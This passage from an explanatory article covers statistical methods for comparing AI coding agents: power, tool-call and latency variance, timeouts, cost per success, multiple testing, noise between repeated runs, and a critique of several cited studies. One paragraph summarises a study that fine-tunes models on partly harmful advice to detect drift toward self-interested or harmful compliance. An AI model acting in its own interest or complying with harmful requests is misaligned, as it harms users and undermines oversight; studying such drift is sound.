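*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* uses the same formula to choose how many times to repeat a whole benchmark. With n = 20, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.89 standard deviations. The exact figure is about 0.91, because a t-test estimates the standard deviation from the same small sample. For the team, that equals 3.6 calls, which is almost exactly the difference the team observed.

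Effort usually changes by a proportion rather than by a fixed amount. An instruction to check every edit, for instance, adds more calls to a task with thirty edits than to one with three. Taking logarithms turns proportional changes into differences. If the logarithms are normally distributed and the original values have coefficient of variation c, the logarithms have standard deviation √ln(1 + c²). With twenty trials per condition, the smallest ratio between conditions that can be detected with 80 percent power is then exp(0.91 × √ln(1 + c²)).

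| Coefficient of variation | Detectable increase | Detectable decrease |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 16% |
| 0.4 | 1.4 times | 30% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 40% |
| 1.0 | 2.1 times | 53% |

Whether an evaluator can detect useful differences with tool calls or latency therefore depends on how much these measures vary when the agent is unchanged, which the evaluator has to measure. If latency has a coefficient of variation of 1.0, a change has to more than double it before twenty trials will reliably show the difference. Detecting a true increase of 10 percent takes about 70 trials per condition at a coefficient of variation of 0.2, about 260 at 0.4 and about 1,200 at 1.0.

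Pairing by task can help more here than with pass rates. In a mixed set of tasks, much of the spread in tool calls may come from some tasks being longer than others, and pairing removes that part. If log call counts in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.8 across twenty tasks, and the coefficient of variation is 0.4, pairing lowers the smallest detectable increase from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.2.

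### The team's tool calls

The standard error of the team's difference is 4 × √(2/20), or 1.26 calls. Dividing 3.6 by this gives a t-statistic of 2.85, for a p-value of about 0.007. The 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 6.2 extra calls per trial.

If the trials were independent and nothing else changed, chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase in calls, so the file probably caused it. The pass rate is still as uncertain as before, and the mean number of calls does not show whether the extra calls were wasted or prevented mistakes.

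The estimate of 3.6 calls may also be too high. With these standard deviations, an observed difference has to exceed about 2.6 calls to be significant. If the file adds 1.8 calls, every experiment that finds a significant increase will overstate it by at least 40 percent. The team can reduce this problem by repeating the comparison and estimating the increase from the new trials alone.

### Choosing a test for skewed data

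Tool calls and latency cannot fall below zero but can be very large when an agent gets stuck in a loop or a tool hangs. One such trial can change the result of a comparison. Suppose nineteen trials with the file had averaged 12 calls, the same as the trials without it, and the twentieth had looped for 84. The mean would still be 15.6, but the standard deviation would be about 17 instead of 4, and the p-value would be about 0.35. The standard deviations in the team's table rule this out, but a table of means alone would not.

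The usual t-test also assumes that both conditions have the same spread. Welch's version drops that assumption, and Jarmak cites work on reinforcement learning that recommends it for small samples. A t-test on the logarithms compares geometric means, which are much less sensitive to one extreme trial than arithmetic means are. The 84-call loop raises the arithmetic mean by 30 percent and the geometric mean by only about 10 percent. The geometric mean is useful for describing typical trials, but it can mislead an evaluator who has to pay for all of them. A file that shortens most trials slightly and sends a few into long loops could lower the geometric mean while raising the total cost. The logarithm is also undefined for a trial with no tool calls.

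Rank tests replace values with their ranks. The Mann-Whitney test checks whether a randomly chosen trial from one condition tends to need more calls than one from the other, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the counterpart for paired tasks. On normal data with many trials, the Mann-Whitney test is about 95 percent as efficient as a t-test, and it can be far more efficient when extreme values are common. It treats the 84-call loop only as the longest trial, so a 30-call loop in its place would count the same. Small counts produce many ties, so the analysis needs a stated rule for handling them. The sign test in *Reward Engine*, for example, leaves out tied tasks.

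An evaluator who cares about total cost can compare the means with a permutation test. If the file makes no difference, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary. Software therefore shuffles the labels among the forty trials thousands of times and counts how often the resulting difference in means is at least as large as the real one. Fisher's exact test applies the same reasoning to passes and failures. In a paired comparison, the software randomly swaps the two labels within each task, so twenty tasks allow 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements.

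The bootstrap looks similar, but work that Jarmak cites found that it can give too many false alarms at small sample sizes. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the wording of requests affects email agents, uses the exact McNemar test for answers that are right or wrong and a paired bootstrap for measures averaged over three runs. With only twenty tasks, shuffling labels within pairs would be safer for the averaged measures.

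Count models describe the number of calls directly. The simplest, the Poisson model, assumes that the variance equals the mean, so a mean of 12 calls implies a standard deviation of about 3.5, close to the team's value of 4. But if the coefficient of variation were 0.6, the standard deviation would be 7.2, and a Poisson test would give a significant difference between identical conditions about 35 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. The negative binomial model avoids this by estimating the extra variance, though twenty trials give only a rough estimate of it.

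Latency varies with how busy the provider is, and no choice of statistical test can remove this effect if the conditions are run at different times. If the team runs all the trials without the file in the morning and all those with it in the afternoon, a busier provider can produce a significant difference by itself. Alternating the conditions or randomising their order, as Bhardwaj does with his trials, spreads such delays over both conditions. Slow trials are also hard to compare in a small sample, because in 36 percent of experiments with twenty trials, every trial is faster than the agent's true 95th percentile.

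### Trials that hit a limit

When the harness stops a trial after 15 minutes, the evaluator learns only that the agent would have needed more than 15. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Suppose five trials would take 8, 10, 12, 20 and 40 minutes without a limit, a mean of 18. With a 15-minute limit, the last two are recorded as 15 and the mean falls to 12. If an instruction file doubled the time each trial needed, all five would reach the limit and the mean would be 15, so the measured increase would be only 25 percent. Leaving out the stopped trials would be worse, because the condition with the file would have no data left.

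This affects real benchmarks such as *DetourBench* (2026), which compares the number of actions an agent takes with the fewest that could solve the task. It recorded 99 failures in 375 trials, and in 95 of those the agent used up its action budget. The effort recorded for those 95 trials is the limit the evaluators chose.

If fewer than half the trials in each condition reach the limit, stopping them there doesn't change the medians. A rank test also works when both conditions have the same limit, because it can treat all the stopped trials as tied for longest. Medical statisticians developed survival analysis for studies that end while some patients are still alive. It uses each stopped trial as evidence that the time exceeds the limit, and can estimate the share of trials still running at any moment up to the limit.

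If an agent gives a wrong answer after two minutes, an analyst of the time to success might record the trial as stopped at two minutes, but standard survival methods would then assume that the agent could still have succeeded, as in the other trials. One alternative is to rank every failure below every success and rank the successes by effort. This rank test uses all the trials and does not reward quick failures, but it measures success as well as effort.

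### Comparing only the trials that passed

Since failed trials are awkward to interpret, many evaluators compare effort only among successes. This can make effort appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose ten easy tasks always take 8 calls each and ten hard ones always take 24 each. Without the file, the agent solves all the easy tasks and two hard ones, and its successful trials average 10.7 calls. With the file, it solves all the easy tasks and eight hard ones, and the average is 15.1. The file adds no calls to any task, but the agent appears to need 42 percent more because it solves more of the hard ones.

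Huang describes this as a selection effect that makes a method look inefficient because it finishes the hard tasks. Counting the calls that failed attempts actually used creates the opposite problem, since an agent that abandons a task after two calls then looks better than one that solves it in six. Huang therefore counts every wrong answer as the full budget of 25 calls. These assigned calls make up 93 to 97 percent of every total, so the resulting index is, as he acknowledges, largely the completion rate on another scale.

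Alier Forment and colleagues compute cost only over completed runs, arguing that an unfinished job has no price. Using one fixed task prevents changes in the mix of easy and hard tasks from affecting the result, but luck still can, because the completed runs may be the ones in which little went wrong. Leaving out failures also hides a large expense, since the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

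The researchers report spending on failed runs separately. Failed runs accounted for 12.9 percent of spending among runs that reached the code-hosting site through a catalogue of predefined tools, and 2.2 percent among runs that used an ordinary command line. The first figure was above 40 percent until the researchers found a faulty credential in one configuration and repeated its runs. A few expensive failures can largely determine this percentage.

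Another option is to compare effort on tasks that both conditions solve. *DetourBench* keeps only the eight tasks that all five of its models solved in all three attempts, so no failures affect the comparison. On the task with the widest spread, the models' averages ranged from 17.0 to 21.7 actions. The evaluators had chosen tasks partly because they separated the models, so these differences may be larger than usual. Huang keeps every task that each method solved at least once and averages the calls over the correct attempts. He says that this does not select on the outcome, but a method that solved a task once in three attempts contributes only the successful attempt. Keeping only tasks that every condition always solves avoids this problem, but it leaves out the hard tasks and, in a set of twenty, may leave very few.

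### Cost per success

Dividing the total cost of all trials by the number of passes accounts for failures without requiring evaluators to choose a penalty for each one. *AI Agent Systems* lists this ratio, cost per successful completion, among its standard measures. It equals the mean cost per trial divided by the pass rate. The team's agent used 240 calls for 18 passes without the file, or 13.3 per pass, and 312 calls for 17 passes with it, or 18.4 per pass. Calls per pass therefore rose by 38 percent, while calls per trial rose by 30 percent.

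The combined figure is less precise than the calls alone because it inherits the uncertainty of the pass rate. If calls and passing are unrelated, each condition contributes approximately

[c² + (1−p)/p] / n

to the variance of the logarithm of the ratio, where c is the coefficient of variation of the calls. For calls per trial, the team's 95% interval runs from about 8 to 56 percent more with the file. For calls per pass, it runs from about 2 to 86 percent. The interval would be wider still if failed trials tended to be longer. At a 50 percent pass rate, the term for passing is 1, far larger than the c² of 0.16 that comes from a coefficient of variation of 0.4.

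Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *SkillJuror* how much the choice of denominator matters. They tested an agent on 82 tasks, with 410 trials in each of three conditions: without a skill (a folder of instructions for the task), with a skill in a single file, and with the same skill split into a short main file and supporting files.

| Condition | Pass rate | Minutes per trial | Minutes per successful trial | Total minutes per pass |
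|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 29.0% | 8.64 | 6.80 | 29.76 |
| Single file | 42.0% | 8.42 | 7.40 | 20.07 |
| Split files | 46.1% | 8.19 | 6.30 | 17.76 |

The agent with no skill was slower per trial than the agent with the single file and much slower per pass, but it was faster among successful trials. A likely reason for this is that it solved mainly the shorter tasks, as in the example of the hard and easy tasks. The split files cost more per trial than the single file ($0.61 against $0.54) but almost the same per pass ($1.31 against $1.28), because more of their trials passed.

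Cost per success also depends on the mix of tasks and the retry rule. *The Retry Tax* (2026) considers a set of tasks in which the agent solves the easy half with probability 0.9 and the hard half with probability 0.1. After one attempt at each task, 90 percent of the unsolved tasks are hard ones. The same agent averages 2 attempts per success when each task gets a single attempt, and about 3.4 when each gets up to four. In the repeated benchmark runs that the paper analyses, raising the cap from one attempt to four completed more tasks but raised the cost per completion from $0.70 to $1.32. Cost-per-success figures are therefore comparable only if the tasks and retry rules match.

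*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recommends publishing the figure together with the pass rate, the cost of failures, the token budget and the policy on invalid runs. In two of its test sets, a cloud model passed every task at its lowest reasoning setting. A higher setting doubled the model's token use and left the number of passes unchanged, so only the measure of effort showed a difference.

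### Testing many measures

An evaluator with complete logs can compare pass rate, tool calls, tokens, cost and latency. If the conditions being compared are identical and the five tests are independent, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. For ten measures it is 40 percent. Effort measures tend to rise and fall together, which lowers these figures, but the chance stays above 5 percent unless the measures are perfectly correlated.

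Reporting only the measure with the smallest p-value hides this problem. The evaluator may also have tried counting steps instead of calls, dropping the trials that timed out, or taking logarithms, and each choice is another chance to find a difference. Altman and Royston warn about the same practice in medicine, where researchers try several cut-points for a continuous measure and publish the most convincing. This creates a high risk of spurious significance, exaggerates the difference and makes the confidence interval too narrow. A cut-point set in advance at a fixed percentile doesn't introduce this bias, according to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, guidelines for cancer research.

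The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. The team's p-value of 0.007 would remain significant if tool calls were one of five measures (threshold 0.01), but not if they were one of ten (threshold 0.005). Holm's version is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Bhardwaj's software uses Holm's version across test scenarios.

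Both corrections reduce power. At a threshold of 0.01, the minimum detectable effect with twenty trials per condition rises from 0.91 to about 1.1 standard deviations. A combined test such as Hotelling's produces a single p-value for all the measures, but an evaluator can't tell from a significant result which measure changed or whether it got worse. Evaluators can avoid this loss of power by choosing one measure and one test before running any trials, and treating differences in the other measures as hypotheses to test on new data.

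## Repeated runs of unchanged agents

Running an unchanged agent many times shows evaluators how much its results vary by chance. Any difference between two batches of these trials must come from chance or from outside conditions, such as a busy server.

### Pass rates on the same 500 tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trials in all. Nothing changed between the ten runs of a configuration, yet the pass rates of its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best.

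The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, or 4,500 trials, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of each.

A set of twenty similar tasks is 25 times smaller, which makes the standard deviation five times larger, or about 7.5 percentage points at the median. Two runs of the same agent on those tasks would differ by at least one pass about four times in five, and by at least two about half the time. These agents passed only 16 to 64 percent of their tasks, and an agent that passes 90 percent would vary somewhat less. Even so, the invented team could easily see a difference of one pass by running its agent twice without the file.

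This variation comes from tasks that an agent solves on some attempts but not others. The model DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. With five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks, or seven or eight in a set of twenty, had mixed results.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation across runs, which stayed the same or rose in all six comparisons, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. Temperature zero should in theory make every run identical, but rounding errors, parallel computation and the way a server groups requests into batches can change which token has the highest probability. Temperature zero also lowered the pass rate of DeepSWE-preview in the researchers' own minimal harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

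A single different token can change the rest of a trial. On a task from the web framework Django, two trials of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the agent wrote in one trial that it would search for a particular class, and in the other that it would check the source code. In the first trial, it searched a single file and later inserted its new method in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. Chance can therefore affect which tools an agent uses, how often it uses them, and whether it succeeds.

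### Luck in the answers and in the choice of tasks

Repeating the same tasks measures only one of the two parts of Miller's variance, E[σ²], which Wang (2025) calls prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. It does not measure the other part, Var(x), which Wang calls data noise because it comes from the choice of questions.

In one of Wang's examples, one model answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly and the other answers 52, and neither ever changes its answers. Repeated runs would show no variation, so the second model would look certain to be better. But a different set of 100 questions could easily move either score by five points, which is more than the gap between them.

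For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, variation between runs accounts for about half of the total variance. Using only that variation gives a standard error of 1.5 points for one run of 500 tasks, but the standard error for performance on similar tasks in general is about 2.1 points.

Wang measured both kinds of noise across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, because models with similar overall scores tend to do badly on the same questions. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore remove much of the noise that remains after pairing. The table gives Wang's figures for a model that solves about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The last column scales these figures to twenty problems.

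| Comparison | Smallest significant difference, 164 problems | Scaled to 20 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 31 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 8 points | 23 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 23 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 2 to 4 points | 6 to 11 points |

Pairing and averaging work much better together because each removes a different kind of noise. The scaled figures are rough because they use a normal approximation that is unreliable for twenty problems. They are also thresholds for significance, and a true difference must be about 1.4 times the threshold to be detected with 80 percent power.

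Wang found a similar benefit on SWE-bench Verified when comparing two versions of a model trained from the same starting checkpoint. In a paired analysis of single attempts, the difference between the versions was 1.7 standard errors. It rose to 3.5 after Wang averaged each version's results over five consecutive training checkpoints.

To decide how many attempts to average, an evaluator needs an estimate of the prediction noise. Wang shows that averaging the variance between attempts at each question gives a far more accurate estimate than running the whole evaluation several times and taking the standard deviation of the overall scores. In a simulation of 100 questions, with five attempts at each and a 50% chance of success, estimates from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of those from the per-question method. A team with twenty tasks can therefore learn a good deal about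 its agent's noise from three or four attempts at each.

Wang's data include only correctness scores. Variation in tool calls and latency may split differently between the two kinds of noise, so evaluators would need to measure that split for their own agents.

### A continuous score on one task

A continuous score retains more information than a pass-or-fail result, but it also varies by chance. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents the same machine-learning task hundreds of times. The task was to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers scored each improved program on a million flights that the agent never saw. The score, AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scores 0.715.

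Researchers tested three harnesses with two models, running each of the six combinations 52 times. The combinations' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, even after the researchers excluded ten trials that broke the task's rules. Scoring a program on a million flights has a standard error of only about 0.0005, so almost all of the spread within a combination came from differences between the programs the agents wrote.

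When the researchers compared two harnesses with the same model by their average scores over three trials, the weaker harness had the higher average in 28 to 44 percent of all possible draws.

The researchers also estimated how many trials per harness they would need to detect the largest difference they had found with each model. The estimates were about 39, 66 and 113 for the three models they eventually tested. Marking each trial as a pass or fail at the median score would have raised the range to roughly 60 to 180, by the efficiency formula for normal scores. The continuous score therefore needs many fewer trials, but twenty are still too few. Because the researchers chose these differences after seeing the results, a comparison planned in advance might need even more trials.

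Other differences were easier to detect. The agents improved on the starting program by an average of 2.7 standard deviations. Switching to a larger model from the same family raised the score by about 0.9 standard deviations, a difference that takes about 21 trials per model to detect. Comparing a single trial of each model would still favour the smaller one 28 percent of the time.

This precision applies only to the task the researchers repeated. When they scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the range of the six averages shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0021, and the programs' improvement over the starting code was only a third as large. The researchers could not have found this by running more trials on the original flights.

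### Spread in cost, tokens and latency

Some differences in cost are large enough to see in very few trials. In an initial study with three trials per combination, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that a trial with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.08 on average in the harness pi (range $0.05 to $0.11) and $1.86 in Claude Code ($1.21 to $2.95). A t-test on the logarithms of these costs gives a p-value of about 0.001, but with so few trials this result depends heavily on the assumption that the log costs are normally distributed. A two-sided permutation test with three trials per condition cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference.

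Most of this difference came from caching, so cost alone would overstate how much extra work Claude Code made the model do. The provider served 97 to 98 percent of pi's input from its cache, but only 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's. At pi's cache share, Claude Code would have cost about $0.20 per trial, or two and a half times as much as pi instead of 23 times. Claude Code got 96 to 97 percent of its input from the cache with a newer version of the model, and the researchers did not establish why caching failed with the older one. They calculated all costs from token counts and list prices because they paid flat subscription fees.

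Smaller differences in cost are much harder to detect. Among 25 combinations with complete cost records, the most expensive of three identical trials typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. For the Hermes harness with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the ratio was 4.6. If costs follow a log-normal distribution, the typical ratio implies a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. With that much variation, twenty trials per condition would be enough to detect a rise to about 1.6 times the original cost.

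Bhardwaj measured tokens and latency in 1,050 trials of each of five models. The table shows his means and standard deviations, with the coefficient of variation (CV) calculated from them.

| Model | Tokens generated | CV | Latency (ms) | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 112 ± 23 | 0.21 | 2,295 ± 465 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 142 ± 31 | 0.22 | 2,920 ± 3,820 | 1.31 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 561 ± 346 | 0.62 | 4,422 ± 3,034 | 0.69 |
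| Llama-4-Maverick | 106 ± 20 | 0.19 | 613 ± 180 | 0.29 |
| Phi-4 | 116 ± 64 | 0.55 | 12,874 ± 11,877 | 0.92 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, latency varied about six times as much as token use, relative to the mean of each. With twenty trials per condition, an evaluator could therefore detect a 1.2-fold rise in tokens but only a 2.5-fold rise in latency. For GPT-5.2, the two measures varied equally. Evaluators therefore need to check how precise each efficiency measure is for the model and provider they are testing.

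These figures combine trials from three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and code generation), so part of the spread comes from differences between the scenarios. The spread within one scenario is smaller on average.

The trials were also much shorter than typical coding work. In the SWE-bench experiment, agents averaged about 31 tool calls per trial, while most of Bhardwaj's trials lasted a few seconds. Longer trials can have steadier latency because random delays partly cancel out. If a trial consists of k similar steps with independent delays, its coefficient of variation is that of one step divided by √k, so a coefficient of 1.3 for one step would fall to about 0.24 over thirty steps. The reduction is smaller if a busy server slows many steps at once or if the number of steps varies between trials.

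### Server load, caching and the order of trials

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a team using a hosted model can't hold the provider's load, routing or software constant. Bhardwaj adds that some providers return stored responses to identical inputs, that rate limits change latency from call to call, and that a provider may update the model during a test. Delays on the provider's side may explain the large spread for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Bhardwaj's figures do not separate them from variation in what the agent did.

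Caching can affect latency as well as cost, because the provider doesn't have to process cached input again. Server load can also affect an agent's answers, because batch size depends on how many requests the server is handling. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* cites work showing that batch size can change a model's output even at temperature zero.

Interleaving (alternating the conditions or randomising their order) reduces these problems. Suppose trials average 100 seconds, with a standard deviation of 20, and the provider becomes 30 percent slower after the first twenty of forty trials. If the invented team runs all the trials without the file first, the trials with it will take about 30 seconds longer on average. The standard error of this difference is about 7 seconds, so the team would almost certainly blame a harmless file for the delay. If the team alternates the conditions, each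 has ten trials in the slow period, so both have an expected average of 115 seconds.

The slowdown still adds spread, raising the standard error to about 9 seconds. The team can bring it back to about 7 by pairing each trial with its neighbour from the other condition and analysing the differences, because both trials in nearly every pair ran at the same server speed.

If strict alternation always puts the trial with the file after the trial without it on the same task, the second trial may run faster because some of its opening text is already in the cache. Randomizing the order within each pair spreads this advantage over both conditions. Running the two trials at the same time also avoids a fixed order, but they may then compete for the same rate limit.

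Bhardwaj varied the temperature and random seed between trials to avoid stored responses. Varying the temperature can change how the agent behaves, so the results may vary more than those of an unchanged agent would.

When trials of two conditions run at different times, an evaluator can still look for signs of drift. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the larger and smaller models on consecutive days, so a change at the provider could have caused the apparent improvement. However, the larger model's average score was the same in the first and second halves of its trials. In their initial study, where the two models' trials overlapped in time, the larger model's advantage was 0.0075, close to the 0.0091 in the main comparison. This makes a provider effect less likely but does not exclude one, because the initial estimate came from only 17 trials and was 1.7 standard errors from zero.

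### The claim of 86 percent detection power

Bhardwaj's behavioral fingerprint records which tools the agent used, the trace's length and cost, how often the agent took each type of action, how deeply it nested its tool calls, and how long and complex the final output was. It also records whether errors occurred and how often the agent recovered from them.

To compare two conditions, Hotelling's test calculates

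T² = [n₁n₂/(n₁+n₂)] × (f̄₁ − f̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄₁ − f̄₂)

Here f̄₁ and f̄₂ are the average fingerprints, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trials, and S is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each measure and the covariance of each pair. With only one measure, T² is the square of the ordinary t-statistic.

The test uses the covariance matrix to detect unusual combinations of changes. Suppose tool calls and tokens have a correlation of 0.9. With twenty trials per condition, a rise of half a standard deviation in both gives a T² of about 2.6, below the significance threshold of 6.7. If calls rise by half a standard deviation while tokens fall by the same amount, T² is about 50, because the two measures rarely move in opposite directions.

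Bhardwaj reports 86 percent power for this test, based on an experiment in which he ran each of five testing methods 25 times on ten combinations of model and scenario. He names the models, scenarios and methods but does not identify any change to the agent's prompt, tools or model between the two sets of traces. He had not yet tested deliberately damaged agents.

Readers need to know what differed between the two sets before they can interpret the 86 percent as power. If both sets came from the same unchanged agent, every detection was a false alarm, and the false alarm rate was 86 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. Changing conditions at the provider or a software fault could produce such a rate. If the sets came from different models, the result would be unsurprising, because average token use varied fivefold between models.

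The same question arises for a version of the system that runs no new trials and uses only recorded traces, which reportedly had 94 percent power. Bhardwaj himself explains that an evaluator cannot check a new version of an agent for regressions without traces from that version. His numbers are also inconsistent, since he gives the fingerprint test's power as 79 or 80 percent in some places and the trace-only version's power as 98 percent in another.

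The agents' perfect pass rate in this experiment also affects the reported 78 percent saving from sequential testing. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials every time because no trial failed. It would often need more trials for an agent that sometimes fails.

### Why more measures can reduce power

Bhardwaj argues that the fingerprint needs fewer trials because it extracts more information from each one. This is true only if enough of the measures respond to the change. Each extra measure adds random differences, so the test's threshold has to be higher to keep false alarms at 5 percent.

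With twenty trials per condition, a t-test on tool calls alone has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that raises calls by 0.91 standard deviations. If the evaluator adds four measures that are unaffected by the change and uncorrelated with calls, Hotelling's test on all five measures has only about a 50 percent chance of detecting it. With thirteen such added measures, the chance falls to about 25 percent.

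Testing several measures together is more sensitive than testing one when a change affects every measure a little. A test of one measure detects a shift of 0.6 standard deviations about 46 percent of the time. If five uncorrelated measures all shift by that amount, Hotelling's test detects the change about 88 percent of the time. Including an unaffected measure can also help if it is correlated with an affected one, because it accounts for some of the chance variation in the affected measure.

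Bhardwaj reduces the number of dimensions by replacing the original measures with a few combinations, called principal components, that retain at least 95 percent of the variance. In preliminary experiments, three to eight components were enough. For the same distance between conditions, fewer dimensions require fewer trials, because the main term in his formula for the required sample size is proportional to the number of dimensions plus one. Five dimensions need about three times as many trials as one.

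However, a change to an agent may not affect the measures that vary most between ordinary trials. If an instruction file causes a rare type of error, the components may capture little of the measure that would reveal it. An evaluator who expects more tool calls is usually more likely to detect an increase by testing tool calls directly.

### Null tests and positive controls

Running the same agent in both conditions shows how often a method raises false alarms. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice on a laboratory scale. Kaplan also uses positive controls, which are changes of known strength, to find out what the method can detect, much as one would check the scale with a 100-gram weight.

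Kaplan used a null test and positive controls to study whether fine-tuning (further training on new data) makes a model more likely to act in its own interest or comply with harmful requests. For the null test, he compared two samples of answers from the same model and found no difference, as expected. For the positive controls, he fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from 0% to 100%.

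In the positive controls, Qwen3.5-9B's answers barely changed until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful, if the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned model gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A null test could not have found this problem, because a method that never detects a change would pass every null test. Evaluators therefore need both null tests and positive controls.

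Kaplan found that the harmful training affected some tendencies much more than others, so an average over all the questions would have missed the change. He also separated the variation in the model's answers from the errors of the language model that judged them. Most of the noise came from the answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

The same checks can work for an agent's tool calls or latency. In a null test, the evaluator runs two batches of the unchanged agent, compares them with the planned statistical test, then repeats the process. If the test's false-alarm rate is 5 percent, twenty comparisons produce one false alarm on average, and four or more only 1.6 percent of the time. A test with an 86 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 17 false alarms.

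Twenty comparisons of this size would take 800 new trials, but an evaluator can save money by dividing a smaller set of recorded trials into two groups in many ways. Random division checks the statistical test but hides any effect of time, because it mixes early and late trials. Comparing each batch with the next preserves time effects, such as that of a slowing server. If the real comparison will interleave trials, the null test should interleave them in the same way.

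For a positive control, the evaluator makes the agent worse by a known amount. Adding a two-second delay to every tool call should raise latency without changing the number of calls, as long as no trial reaches a time limit. An instruction to read every file twice should increase the number of tool calls and may leave the pass rate unchanged. The share of comparisons that detect each change estimates power directly, without assuming normal distributions. Repeating the test with smaller and smaller changes shows how small a change the method can detect. Bhardwaj's software can already alter an agent's prompt, tools, model or context, so it could be used to test his fingerprint in this way.

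The hypothetical team could start by running 20 more trials without the file, interleaved with 20 more with it. If the new trials without the file again average about 12 tool calls and those with it still average more than 15, the original difference probably wasn't caused by when the trials were run. If both average about 15, something other than the file probably caused the original increase.

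## Controlled comparisons of instructions, skills and agent software

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran much the same experiment as the invented team, but on hundreds of tasks. They studied context files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which many software projects use to tell coding agents how the code is organised and which commands to use. In each task, an agent had to fix a bug or add a feature in a Python repository. A trial passed if the changed code passed all the task's tests.

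The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The repositories in SWE-bench Lite have no context files written by developers. The researchers also built CTXBench, a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories that do have such files. The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file written by a model. On CTXBench, each agent also attempted every task once with the developers' file.

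| File added | Trials per condition, four agents together | Pass rate | Steps per trial | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, SWE-bench Lite | 1,200 | −0.5 points (p = 0.87) | +2.45 (p = 0.029) | +20% (p < 0.00001) |
| Generated, CTXBench | 552 | −2 points (p = 0.37) | +3.92 (p = 0.00004) | +23% (p = 0.0006) |
| Developers', CTXBench | 552 | +2.4 points (p = 0.21) | +3.34 (p = 0.00002) | +19% (p = 0.013) |

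The paper calls the last cost figure a maximum, but it matches the average of the four agents' increases.

Both kinds of file made the agents work more, and neither changed the pass rate significantly. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, concluded that context files tend to reduce success, while the revised version calls the effects marginal and not statistically significant. The estimated effect on the pass rate was negative for generated files and positive, at 2.4 points, for developer-written files. If that gain is real, an evaluator who treated extra steps as a sign of failure would reject files that help.

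These p-values don't rule out effects large enough to matter in practice. On CTXBench they imply a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +2 points for the effect of generated files and −1 to +6 for the effect of the developers' files. Results for individual agents varied more. Sonnet 4.5 passed 90 of the 138 tasks instead of 101 with a generated file, and Qwen3-30B-Coder passed 74 instead of 63 with the developers' file. Each of these eight-point changes comes from one run per condition and is less than 1.5 standard errors from zero if the runs are treated as independent.

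In a follow-up with GPT-5.2, the researchers removed one part of the generated files at a time. Removing the instructions on testing lowered the cost per task by 16 percent on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.0035) and 21 percent on CTXBench (p = 0.023). The pass rate rose by 3.4 points on one benchmark (p = 0.099) and fell by 1.5 points on the other (p = 0.80). Removing the instructions on tools lowered the cost on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.0012) but not on CTXBench (p = 0.97). Of these three reductions, only the two on SWE-bench Lite remain significant after Holm's correction for the six cost tests.

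The files may have little effect on passes partly because they repeat what the repository already explains. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from CTXBench, generated files raised the pass rate by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents they tested. A context file could therefore help more in a project with little documentation.

### The same comparison with twenty trials

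An experiment with twenty trials per condition would probably have missed these increases in effort. If the true effect of a generated file on steps in CTXBench equals the estimate, the p-value implies that twenty trials per condition, spread over the same four agents, would show a significant difference about 12 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent power would require about 260 trials per condition.

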